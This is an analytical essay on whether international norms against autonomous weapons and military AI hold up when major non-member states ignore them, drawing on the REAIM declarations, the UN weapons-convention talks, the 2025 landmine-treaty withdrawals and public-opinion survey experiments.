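# Whether norms against dangerous AI use survive when states outside the coalition ignore them

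## The norms in question and what their erosion would look like

An international norm against dangerous uses of artificial intelligence (AI) is a shared standard for what states may and may not do with it. Most of the work on such norms concerns war, and above all autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Governments that want limits on these weapons usually ask for human control, meaning that a person can understand, direct and stop a use of force and answer for it. Diplomats have discussed the matter at the United Nations for more than a decade, and since 2023 groups of states have also endorsed political declarations on military AI. As of November 2026, the United States, China and Russia have not endorsed the newest declaration, and none of them backed a call for treaty negotiations that 163 states voted for in October.

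So the states that accept limits may have to live with, and possibly fight, powerful states that do not. It is unclear whether the limits would hold under those conditions. Armies may decide that restraint puts them at too great a disadvantage, voters may stop demanding it, and officials may start to read the rules loosely. But condemnation can make using a weapon politically damaging even for a state that never renounced it. AI norms are too new to settle the question, so much of the evidence comes from older bans on landmines and chemical weapons, and from survey experiments.

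### Why outsiders break no promise

Scholars of international relations use "norm" to mean a standard that applies to states of a given kind, whether or not it is written into law. A member, here, is a state that has joined a treaty or endorsed a declaration containing the norm, and a non-member is a state that has done neither. Outside defection is when a non-member continues to do what the norm forbids.

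A state outside the coalition does not breach a treaty by ignoring it, because under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. Russia never joined the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel mines, so it does not violate that treaty when it lays such mines in Ukraine, although the treaty's members have promised not to use them. A political declaration creates no legal duties even for the states that endorse it.

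A rule that becomes customary law binds even states that never signed a treaty, and most international lawyers think the ban on chemical weapons has done so. Few would say the same of a separate rule on autonomous weapons. General humanitarian law, however, already applies to everyone. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that anyone using an autonomous weapon must still distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. A non-member that releases such a weapon into a crowded market therefore breaks the law, but the same law would apply if it used a crewed bomber.

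When a member of the coalition breaches the norm, the other members have a grievance and often a procedure for pursuing it. They also learn that the member's commitments are less reliable than they thought. When a state outside the coalition ignores the norm, the members have no such claim against it, and they often learn little that they did not know when they joined. If outside defection still weakens the norm, it must do so in some other way.

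### Four forms of erosion

Erosion means a weakening of the norm among its own members. Defection by outside states may cause erosion, but counting that defection as erosion would make the argument circular. An autonomous weapon built in Russia, for example, does not by itself show that the norm is failing in Norway. Observers should look for a change in what members do or say, which can take four forms.

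The most visible form of erosion is exit, or formal withdrawal. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. Breach is less visible, since a member stays in the treaty but does what it promised not to do, usually while denying it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and UN-backed investigators later found that its forces had used sarin in 2017, which the government denied.

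Dilution narrows what a rule forbids without changing its wording. The United States is a party to the UN convention against torture, but in 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as severe as the pain of something like organ failure. The treaty text stayed the same, and officials could still say that the United States did not torture. In open justification, officials drop that pretence and defend the forbidden act by name. In January 2017 President Trump told a television interviewer that he believed torture works.

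Openly rejecting a norm damages it more than violating it and lying about the violation. A government that lies still treats getting caught as embarrassing. The International Court of Justice made a similar point in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, reasoning that a state that defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within a rule tends to confirm the rule. A government that calls the rule foolish weakens it, even if the government has not yet broken it.

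A tally of violations is a poor measure of a norm's health. It gives the same weight to a violation that brings sanctions and one that draws little reaction. It can also fall while the norm weakens. Once Poland is out of the landmine treaty, it can lay mines without adding to the count, and a government that defines the banned conduct narrowly enough will comply fully. A low count may also mean only that nobody has yet had the means or the occasion to break the rule.

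A further problem with autonomous weapons is that nobody can count their use. In a single week in November 2026, news reports disagreed about whether fully autonomous weapons were in use at all. *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, an AFP report in The Times of Israel, said Russia was reportedly using fully autonomous drones "to deadly effect" in Ukraine. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cited experts who said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. In Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists claimed that drones that strike independently had been deployed in a few cases, but not widely.

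These accounts may differ partly because they define "fully autonomous" differently. A drone strike that a person approved can also look identical from the ground to one that nobody approved, and A News notes that public information often does not establish how much a human was involved in a given attack. Better evidence would be what members say when accused, whether other members object, what members buy, and what exceptions they start asking for.

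### How settled a norm is

An outsider's conduct probably matters more to a new norm than to an old one. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, 1998), the usual source for describing the difference, divides a norm's life into three stages. During emergence, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that some practice is wrong. If enough governments agree, a cascade follows, in which states adopt the norm largely because others have, since they want to look legitimate and dislike being the odd one out. The last stage is internalization, when officials and soldiers follow the norm from habit and hardly anyone argues about it.

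Finnemore and Sikkink place the tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade at very roughly a third of all states. The landmine campaign reached that mark in the spring of 1997, with about 60 supporting states, and 124 states signed the treaty that December. Finnemore and Sikkink also argue that some states count for more than others, namely those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. Many norms never reach the tipping point. The model mainly covers how norms rise, with much less on how they erode. Still, a useful first question about any AI norm is how far it has progressed through these stages.

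### The REAIM declarations

The broadest political texts on military AI come from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea began. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states endorsed a modest "Call to Action". They affirmed that humans remain responsible for decisions in which a military uses AI, and invited states to write national strategies and principles for the technology. Both the United States and China endorsed it. Russia was not invited to the summit.

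The Seoul summit of September 2024 produced a fuller document, the "Blueprint for Action," which covers risk assessments, legal reviews of new systems, appropriate human involvement in the use of force, and measures to build confidence between rival states. Sixty-one states, including the United States, endorsed it at the close. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it.

The text at the February 2026 meeting in A Coruña, Spain, was "Pathways to Action". Its endorsers affirm human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encourage clear chains of command, thorough testing, and training for operators. They also encourage governments to share information about their national oversight, where national security allows. About 85 states attended, and 35 endorsed the text at the close, not including the United States or China.

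That number had grown to 45 by early July 2026, according to the Spanish foreign ministry's page for REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The endorsers include Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, Russia, Israel or India. Several endorsers have a likely enemy that did not endorse. Ukraine is at war with Russia, Finland and Norway border Russia, South Korea faces North Korea, and Pakistan faces India.

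None of the three texts bans a weapon or provides for inspection or penalties. Neither does a separate declaration on military AI and autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed.

It is also hard to tell when a state has abandoned a soft text of this kind. The United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts but not the 2026 one. It has not withdrawn its name from the earlier texts, and there is no procedure for doing so. A government may fail to sign out of hostility, distraction or slow paperwork, and the ten names added after the summit suggest that paperwork was sometimes the reason. The three totals alone therefore cannot show that members have defected. The safer, narrower conclusion is that the two strongest military powers in AI both signed a statement of this kind in 2023 and neither did in 2026.

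### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States are trying to negotiate binding rules through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols restricting mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, and works by consensus. States outside the proposed norm therefore take part in the Geneva negotiations over it, and any one of them can block the text.

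An expert group did the preparatory work from 2024 to 2026. Its draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group worked on the understanding that no part of the text had consensus until the whole text did. According to a UN transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The states agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding.

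Even those elements fell short of what the treaty's supporters wanted. In a working paper for the group's last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed also prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and limiting those still permitted to targets that are military by nature. Many campaigners see the ban on targeting people as the central issue.

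The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year, but its resolutions are not binding. In December 2024, according to the UN, 166 states voted for a resolution on the subject, 3 voted against (Russia, Belarus and North Korea) and 15 abstained. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted the 2025 text that November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions.

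The October 2026 resolution, also voted on in the First Committee, called for negotiations on an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to the Times of Israel. The United States and Israel joined the three states that had voted no in 2024, and China abstained. Small changes in the totals mean little because the resolutions differ in wording and the 2024 figure comes from the full Assembly, but the United States' move into opposition is meaningful.

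The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations. The United States preferred non-binding guidelines, drafted over five years. Russia held up the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported this demand, according to IBTimes UK.

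*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account rely on what delegates reportedly said in private. He writes that a clear majority began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but by Friday night they were giving up that goal in exchange for agreement. They first replaced the "protocol" with an instrument that would contain binding and non-binding provisions and was presumed to be a protocol, then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning, the text on screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions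 had been removed.

States gave themselves until 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus, and the expert group may recommend what legal status it should have. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (A News, 2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement" that leaves the path to a binding instrument open. A News also reports that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both can be right, because the new mandate allows for a treaty but could also lead only to another two years of talks.

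The majority gave up words in a draft that night, but no member loosened a rule it had already accepted, so this was not erosion. The episode does show one way outsiders can weaken a norm without using a weapon. Where they hold a veto, they can get the text watered down before anyone has joined it.

### A norm, or only a hope

A non-binding declaration may record what its endorsers would like to become normal rather than what they already feel obliged to do. If so, there is little to erode. Turkey, for example, endorsed the A Coruña text, which includes language on human responsibility. Yet according to the UN transcript of the expert group's closing session in September 2026, its delegate took the position that references to human control set no new legal standard beyond existing law.

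Turkey's position is coherent, and it poses a problem for the norm of human control. If human control only restates what humanitarian law already requires, the norm is well established but not new, and the declarations add little. Any requirement beyond existing law rests only on the declarations of a few dozen governments.

Counting supporters does not resolve this, because the result depends on whether one counts votes or endorsements. The 163 states that voted for negotiations are about 84 percent of the UN's membership, far above Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, while the 45 that endorsed the A Coruña text are about 23 percent, which is below it. The lower figure is probably the better guide to commitment, because a government with no autonomous weapons programme gives up almost nothing by voting for negotiations, though endorsing the text also requires little. Both groups lack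 the states that matter most to the norm's purpose.

Votes can also understate support for a norm. In 2025 the First Committee adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that incorporate AI. The UN lists 118 states in favour, nine against and 44 abstaining. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although all three had pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi had affirmed the same principle for the United States and China.

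For autonomous weapons, the better evidence is what a member did before the pressure came. Suppose that in 2028 a government that endorsed the A Coruña declaration buys a weapon that selects and attacks people on its own. The purchase is erosion if that government had earlier turned down such a weapon, written human approval into its military orders, or criticised another state for not requiring that approval. If it had done none of these things, the purchase shows only that endorsing the declaration had not changed much.

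## Military disadvantage: when restraint becomes too costly for exposed members

The usual argument for dropping a weapons ban is military. When a government has given up a weapon that a likely enemy has kept, its generals warn that this will mean losing lives or territory if war comes. How much weight the government should give this warning depends on how likely war is, how much the weapon would help, and what the government would lose by abandoning the ban.

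### A condition for staying

A simple inequality puts these considerations together. A member keeps the norm as long as

p × B < S + V

Here p is the member's exposure, meaning the chance that, within its government's planning period, it will fight the non-member that uses the forbidden practice. B is the military gain from having the weapon in that war, compared with using only weapons the norm allows. S is the harm the member would suffer from sanctions and lost standing if it abandoned the norm. V is the value it puts on the rule itself, perhaps because its citizens find the weapon repugnant or do not want it on their own soil. B, S and V are in the same units. The condition multiplies only B by p because the weapon helps only if war comes, whereas a state that leaves a treaty bears the losses S and V immediately.

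No government calculates this explicitly, and nobody could measure V. The condition is still useful because an outsider can push a member out by changing either B or p, and the two changes have different implications for the norm.

An outsider's use of the weapon may raise B. Fighter aircraft, for instance, are worth far more against an enemy that has an air force, since they serve largely to shoot down other aircraft. The matching incentive is the extra gain a state gets from a weapon because its rival also uses it, and it is the most direct way for outside defection to weaken a norm. But p can also rise when the outsider's use of the forbidden weapon hasn't changed, for example if the outsider masses troops on the border or invades another state.

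The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | p | B | p × B | S + V | Member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 2% | 60 | 1.2 | 5 | stays |
| The rival's use makes the weapon worth more | 2% | 100 | 2 | 5 | stays |
| War becomes likelier | 10% | 60 | 6 | 5 | leaves |
| Both | 10% | 100 | 10 | 5 | leaves |

Doubling p has the same effect as doubling B, so the table does not prove that threats matter more than rival arsenals. In these numbers, p rises fivefold while B rises by only two thirds. Which matters more depends on how much each changes in practice. At an exposure of 2 percent, B would have to pass 250 before the member left. With B at 60, p would only have to pass about 8 percent. A government's estimate of the risk of war can rise that far in a week. An old weapon seems unlikely to become four times as useful because the enemy has it too, though a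 new one might.

The two terms also interact, so the rise in B from 60 to 100 adds 0.8 to the pressure on a member with 2 percent exposure and 4 to the pressure on one with 10 percent. Outside defection should therefore put the most pressure on members that already fear a war.

### What ministers mean by a prisoner's dilemma

Ministers often describe the problem with a term from game theory. At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". As Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported, he saw them as caught between restricting military AI responsibly and not wanting to limit themselves in comparison with adversaries. (Attendees also gave Waldersee a reason for hesitating that had nothing to do with adversaries, namely tension between the United States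 and its European allies.)

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. If coalition members literally faced this dilemma, defection by outside states would not be their reason for defecting. The Netherlands, for example, would want the forbidden weapon even if Russia gave it up.

Brekelmans probably had in mind something closer to an assurance game, in which a state prefers to hold back as long as its rival does and arms only because it expects the rival to arm. Defection by states outside the coalition does real damage in this game, but a believable promise from the rival would repair it.

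A member's exposure determines which game it is in. With the invented numbers above, suppose that B is 60 if the rival abstains from the weapon and 100 if the rival uses it. A member with an exposure below 5 percent stays in either case. A member above about 8 percent leaves in either case, which is the prisoner's dilemma. A member in between stays if the rival abstains and leaves if the rival uses the weapon. If the matching incentive is small, this middle range is narrow and few members will be in it.

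### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing agreements

The best-known formal account of why states leave agreements comes from environmental economics. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) starts from the fact that no higher authority can make states keep a treaty, so its members must want to keep it. In the first of his two models, the number of members, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders are determined together. In the second, states deal with each other indefinitely and can punish cheating, but only in ways that would survive renegotiation. In both models, when many countries share a resource, a treaty can do little better than no treaty at all.

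Suppose that each unit of pollution cut anywhere is worth 1 to every country, and that cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. A coalition of k countries counts the benefit to all its members, so each of them cuts k units. In a coalition of four, each member gains 16 from the members' combined cuts and spends 8 on its own, for a net gain of 8. If one member leaves, the other three cut only 3 units each. The leaver gains 9 from their cuts and 1 from its own, which costs it 0.5, so it nets 9.5 and is better off outside. In a coalition of three, staying and leaving both yield 4.5, so no member gains by leaving. Three is therefore the largest stable coalition in this example, however many countries there are.

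Other assumptions give different coalition sizes. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that for some problems three countries are "too many", while for others even 200 is a small number. He also concluded that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve most. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, he explains that large gains from cooperation call for stiff penalties against free riders, which states often will not impose because the penalties hurt them too.

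Real treaties are much larger than the simple model allows. The landmine treaty had 166 members before the recent exits. The average environmental agreement has 25, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Harstad's explanation is that when one country stays out, the rest may sign only a short-term agreement while they wait for it to return, which discourages investment in clean technology. Staying out is then worse for the absent country than Barrett's models assume.

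That number is less puzzling than it looks, because arms restraint differs from pollution control. A state that quits a climate treaty still benefits from the emission cuts of those who stay. Poland gets no comparable benefit from Portugal's lack of landmines. It worries about one or two particular enemies, so the total number of members hardly matters to it. Restraint also demands much more of some states than of others. Costa Rica has no army and can keep almost any weapons ban without sacrifice, and many of the 166 were probably giving up very little.

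Restraint by other states can either weaken or strengthen a state's reasons for restraint. When damage grows faster as pollution accumulates, cuts by other countries make a country's own cuts less worthwhile. With weapons, a rival's restraint tends to make a state's own restraint easier. Barrett notes that where other countries' efforts lower a country's own costs, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. His later book *Why cooperate?* covers mutual restraint in its own chapter, apart from problems that depend on the combined efforts of all states.

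One of his arguments does apply to weapons. A state has to comply with a treaty only while it is a party, so a treaty that cannot deter members from leaving cannot do much to deter the forbidden act either. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer provides for trade restrictions against non-members. The landmine treaty has no such penalty, and a member that is at peace can withdraw with six months' notice and then lawfully have mines.

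### How five states left the landmine treaty

The 1997 treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines. Lithuania ratified it in 2003, Estonia acceded in 2004 and Latvia in 2005. Finland and Poland joined in 2012.

Russia never joined the treaty. It had laid antipersonnel mines in Chechnya, and ICDS, a defence think tank in Tallinn, says it has the world's largest stockpile. All five governments therefore gave up the weapon knowing that the neighbour they had most reason to fear would keep it. They also kept their promise. Latvia finished destroying its stock in 2010. Finland destroyed the last of about a million mines in 2015, and Poland destroyed more than a million by 2016, although Russia had seized Crimea in 2014.

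In February 2022 Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where it has laid mines on an enormous scale. For three years none of the five left the treaty. In December 2024 Finland's defence minister said that his country was considering it. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawal to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement on 1 April. Parliaments approved the withdrawals, and the governments then gave formal notice.

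| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

No humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Some of the states that left are now acquiring antipersonnel mines. On the day Poland's exit took effect, its deputy defence minister announced that Poland would use mines to defend its eastern borders (Kyiv Post, *Poland Exits Landmine Ban Treaty, Plans to Deploy Mines Along Eastern Border*). Lithuania's defence ministry had said it would open talks on buying or producing mines after Lithuania withdrew (The Baltic Times, *Lithuania formally withdraws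 from Ottawa Convention*, 2025). The Baltic states plan to lay antipersonnel mines only if fighting starts, ICDS reports.

The treaty requires a state that leaves to explain why, and the UN, which keeps the treaty's records, published each explanation under the state's name. In the shortest, *Finland* (United Nations, 2025), the Finnish government wrote that it had to be ready for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare", without mentioning Russia or Russia's mines. In *Latvia* (United Nations, 2025), the Latvian government cited the invasion of Ukraine and argued that no alternative could replace what antipersonnel mines add to its defences. In *Estonia* (United Nations, 2025), the Estonian government cited the growth of military threats since it joined the treaty and the need for "the broadest possible flexibility of action".

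Lithuania made the fullest military case. Its government wrote in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025) that mines would slow an invasion, reinforce other barriers and wear down enemy soldiers psychologically. It also pointed out that Ukraine's membership of the mine ban treaty had not stopped Russia from mining Ukraine. Poland's government complained in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025) that enemies might exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint".

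Poland told the other members in Geneva that June that "effective disarmament cannot be one-sided." At the same meeting, Estonia (2025) concluded from Ukraine's experience that a ban that applies to only one side may not spare that side from the enemy's mines, but may deprive it of mines for its own defence.

### Russia's army and Russia's mines

Russia was outside the treaty both when these states joined and when they left, so its absence alone cannot explain why they left. The most obvious change was in p. All five notices cite a worse security situation, but only Lithuania's mentions Russia's use of mines.

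The invasion raised the risk of war, but it also made Russia a user of mines on a vast scale next door to these countries, so the timing alone cannot separate the two routes. Estonia's mines would probably not be worth much less if Russia had none, since a minefield slows advancing infantry whether or not the infantry has mines of its own. If Estonian troops had to attack through a Russian minefield, they would need clearing equipment, not more mines. The incentive to acquire mines because an opponent has them therefore looks weak.

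Russia's practice may also have mattered as an example to other governments. In late 2022 its forces began building the Surovikin Line, a fortified belt more than 800 kilometres long in southern Ukraine. ICDS credits the line with a significant role in blunting Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. Governments that had thought of mines as obsolete could have revised their estimate of B after seeing this. They could have learned the same thing from an outsider's example if the line had stopped another country's army.

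Estonia's argument is also relevant to V. One reason to ban mines is to keep your own fields clear of them. If the enemy will mine those fields anyway, that reason is somewhat weaker. Here the outsider's practice directly weakens the case for membership, but only for a member that expects invasion.

The shock of February 2022 alone does not easily explain the three-year delay. In November 2024 the United States, another non-member, agreed to supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, traces the exits partly to that decision. By early 2025 the Trump administration was casting doubt on its commitment to defend European allies, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Why five European countries want to allow anti-personnel mines again*. That doubt could have raised both the perceived chance of a Russian attack and the value of weapons a country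 could use without American help. Leaving together may also have lowered S for each of the five countries.

I would still put most of the weight on p, with some caution.

The five exits are closer to one case than to five, since these states faced the same enemy and acted within a few months of each other. Governments also have a motive to stress the threat, because it makes leaving sound forced. Since nobody can observe S or V, almost any exit could be attributed to a rise in p after the fact. The stronger evidence is that these states had earlier kept the ban for twelve to twenty-two years beside a neighbour that had never accepted it.

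### Lithuania and cluster munitions

Lithuania's departure from the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions gives more support to the idea that outsiders matter in themselves. The convention bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode at first and kill people later. Lithuania signed it on the first day and ratified it in 2011. It gave notice on 6 September 2024 and left on 6 March 2025, before any state had left the landmine treaty.

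In the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), the government explained that it had signed the cluster munitions convention early to set an example, hoping that every other state in the region would follow. It wrote that this had not happened, and that one country outside the convention had attacked Ukraine and used cluster munitions widely. Lithuania had reasoned like a player in an assurance game, who holds back in the expectation that others will too. Neither Russia nor Lithuania's allies Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland had joined.

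Yet the neighbours had also been outside the treaty in 2014 and 2020, when Lithuania was still urging other countries to give up cluster munitions. Its government also cited the changed security situation and claimed that newer ones leave fewer unexploded bomblets, which would reduce V if true. Disappointment with outsiders may have contributed to the decision, but Lithuania acted only once the danger had grown.

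### Ukraine and the rule against leaving in wartime

Ukraine was still a member of the landmine treaty when it was invaded. It has used antipersonnel mines since 2022 and received more from the United States in 2024, both in violation of the treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). For a country under invasion, p is 100 percent, so with the invented numbers the military gain would be 60 against an S + V of 5. A state may lose more standing by breaking a treaty than by leaving it lawfully, but the loss would have to be many times greater to deter a state already under invasion.

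Ukraine could not lawfully leave the treaty while it was at war. Under Article 20, a withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a state that is in an armed conflict when the six months end remains a party until the conflict is over. On 29 June 2025, President Zelensky said that he had signed a decree proposing withdrawal. Three weeks later, the government instead notified the UN that it had decided, in accordance with the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, to "suspend the operation" of the treaty as of 17 July (United Nations, *Ukraine*, 2025).

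The landmine treaty has no provision for suspension. Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that nobody could have foreseen the present circumstances when Ukraine joined. ICDS reads this as an appeal to the doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from a treaty. It finds the argument hard to sustain because the treaty is meant to restrain states in armed conflict. The other members rejected Ukraine's suspension in December 2025.

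The rule against leaving in wartime gives a member at peace a reason to leave early if it expects to need mines. ICDS thinks that Ukraine's predicament helps explain why its neighbours left when they did. A government willing to break the treaty could stay in until war began, but only if it had mines to lay. Ukraine still had some 4.3 million from the Soviet era in late 2024, according to Liang. Latvia, Finland and Poland had destroyed theirs under the treaty, and as members they could not make or buy more. They had to either leave in peacetime or enter any war without mines.

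### Whether the mines are worth having

Humanitarian organisations mostly accept that fear of Russia is reasonable. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, acknowledged the "legitimate fears" of Russia's neighbours on the day the Baltic exits took effect. ICBL (2025), the international campaign behind the treaty, told the June meeting that it understood these fears but that antipersonnel mines "WILL NOT solve the problem". In terms of the condition, they accept that p has risen but dispute B.

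Stohl argues that these mines have "limited military utility" and that leaving is highly unlikely to give the departing states a significant advantage. Human Rights Watch stresses the danger to their own civilians, since mines harm soldiers and civilians alike and stay dangerous long after a war. Authorities in Finland and Poland still get requests to clear explosives from the Second World War. More than 80 percent of landmine victims are civilians, according to Red Cross figures that SWI swissinfo.ch cites.

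If the critics are right, exit was a mistake even at the higher level of threat. If B in the invented example drops from 60 to 30, a member with an exposure of 10 percent faces a pressure of 3, which is less than its S + V of 5, so it should stay.

The Surovikin Line is the obvious counterexample, but it is inconclusive because the ICDS account covers landmines in general, including the anti-vehicle mines that the treaty permits, and the line also had trenches and other obstacles. B includes only what antipersonnel mines add to those defenses. They may add a good deal, because armies lay them among anti-vehicle mines to keep engineers from removing those by hand. But neither the departing governments nor their critics estimate the size of this contribution in these statements. Estonia's government wrote that it was relying on an "assumption" that the mines could play a considerable role.

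A government acts on its own estimate of B, even if that estimate is wrong, so the critics' argument matters in practice. If the threat is real and lasting, convincing defence ministries that a weapon is less useful than they think may be one of the few ways left to keep exposed members in the coalition.

### From landmines to autonomous weapons

Exposed states have so far had little reason to avoid the AI declarations. Finland left the landmine treaty in January 2026 and has since endorsed the A Coruña declaration. The two decisions are consistent because the declaration bans no weapon, and Finland gives up almost no military advantage by endorsing it. So the endorsement is weak evidence of how Finland would treat a binding ban on autonomous weapons.

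Such a ban would put B under much more strain. Armies have used mines for generations and have a fair idea of what they do, but the value of autonomous weapons is uncertain and may rise quickly as the technology improves, even if no rival adopts them. The incentive to match a rival may also be larger for some uses of AI, especially where the faster side wins. If so, the landmine case could understate how much defection by outside states matters, because an enemy's possession of mines seems to have added little to their value.

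Members might also give less warning before they abandon a limit on AI weapons. The five countries that left the landmine treaty debated the decision publicly for months, partly because they had no mines and had to leave before they could get any. A state whose drones can already find and track targets, but wait for a person to approve the strike, may be able to remove the approval step by changing software or orders. It could therefore comply with a treaty until the first weeks of a war, without needing to leave in advance.

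## Public support: what citizens accept once rivals have the weapon

A government that lets its drones strike without human approval risks losing votes if most voters find such weapons repugnant, so it may hold back even when its generals want to go ahead. This repugnance is part of V, the value a member puts on the rule itself in the condition for staying. But if news of Russian or Chinese autonomous weapons persuades voters that their own country needs some too, V falls, and giving up restraint becomes politically less risky.

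This can only happen if events abroad change what citizens think, and if officials care what citizens think. Researchers have fairly good evidence that events abroad change opinion, at least among Americans, but thinner evidence that officials care about it.

### The nuclear experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups of respondents different versions of a question or story. A large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the wording. Much of the work on autonomous weapons follows an experiment on nuclear weapons that Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2013. Other scholars, notably Nina Tannenwald, had argued that a taboo helped explain why no state had used nuclear weapons since 1945. If Americans held that taboo unconditionally, telling them that a nuclear weapon would work better than a conventional one should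 hardly have changed their answers.

In one version of a survey experiment, a nuclear strike on a laboratory in Syria was twice as likely to succeed as a conventional strike but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Even so, 39 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike and 52 percent were willing to approve it, according to a passage that a reader quoted on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog. Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein repeated the study with some changes and found that willingness to use nuclear weapons depended greatly on how many civilians would die.

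Press and his co-authors varied how useful the weapon was (B in the condition for staying). Their experiment suggests that people can set aside their aversion to a weapon when they see a good enough reason, even if the norm against it is much older than the one against autonomous weapons. The experiment did not vary whether an enemy had the weapon, so it does not show whether a rival's arsenal is a good enough reason.

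### Horowitz's experiments and Carpenter's objections

In a 2016 article in Research & Politics, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how context affects Americans' support for autonomous weapons. He used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the population. Among respondents given no context, 48 percent opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Respondents who read that other countries or armed groups were developing them were significantly more supportive of American development, and support for using them rose when they would protect American troops.

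Horowitz put the finding more strongly in a lecture. He said that moral qualms go away "all of a sudden" once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, interpreted Horowitz's data differently. Her 2013 survey had found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons. In her post on Duck of Minerva, she argued that leading questions can get respondents to say almost anything, so researchers should ask neutral questions and let people explain their answers. She also thought the experiment was biased because Horowitz had told people that the weapons would protect soldiers or work better, but not that they might malfunction, kill civilians or make war more likely. People in her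 survey had raised such worries unprompted.

Her deeper objection concerned the "public conscience". Campaigners for a ban take this phrase from the Martens Clause, an old provision of the laws of war, and cite polls to show that autonomous weapons offend it. Carpenter argued that conscience is about what people think is right, whereas Horowitz had measured when they would set it aside for practical reasons. She added that half of his respondents stayed opposed even when he told them the weapons were necessary and effective. (That is slightly more than the 48 percent who were opposed without any prompting, so the two figures probably come from different questions.)

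Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had wanted to know whether opposition would survive the kinds of argument that politicians make, not to measure the public conscience. Most Americans know little about these weapons, so their answers to a neutral question may be what the political scientist John Zaller calls non-attitudes, which people make up on the spot and easily change. Horowitz had left out a version in which the weapons performed worse, since Carpenter had already shown that opposition was high to begin with. In a comment under a shorter version of the reply, Carpenter wrote that she did not object to survey experiments as such, but to his conclusion that it was "too early" to say that public opposition put these weapons in breach of the Martens Clause.

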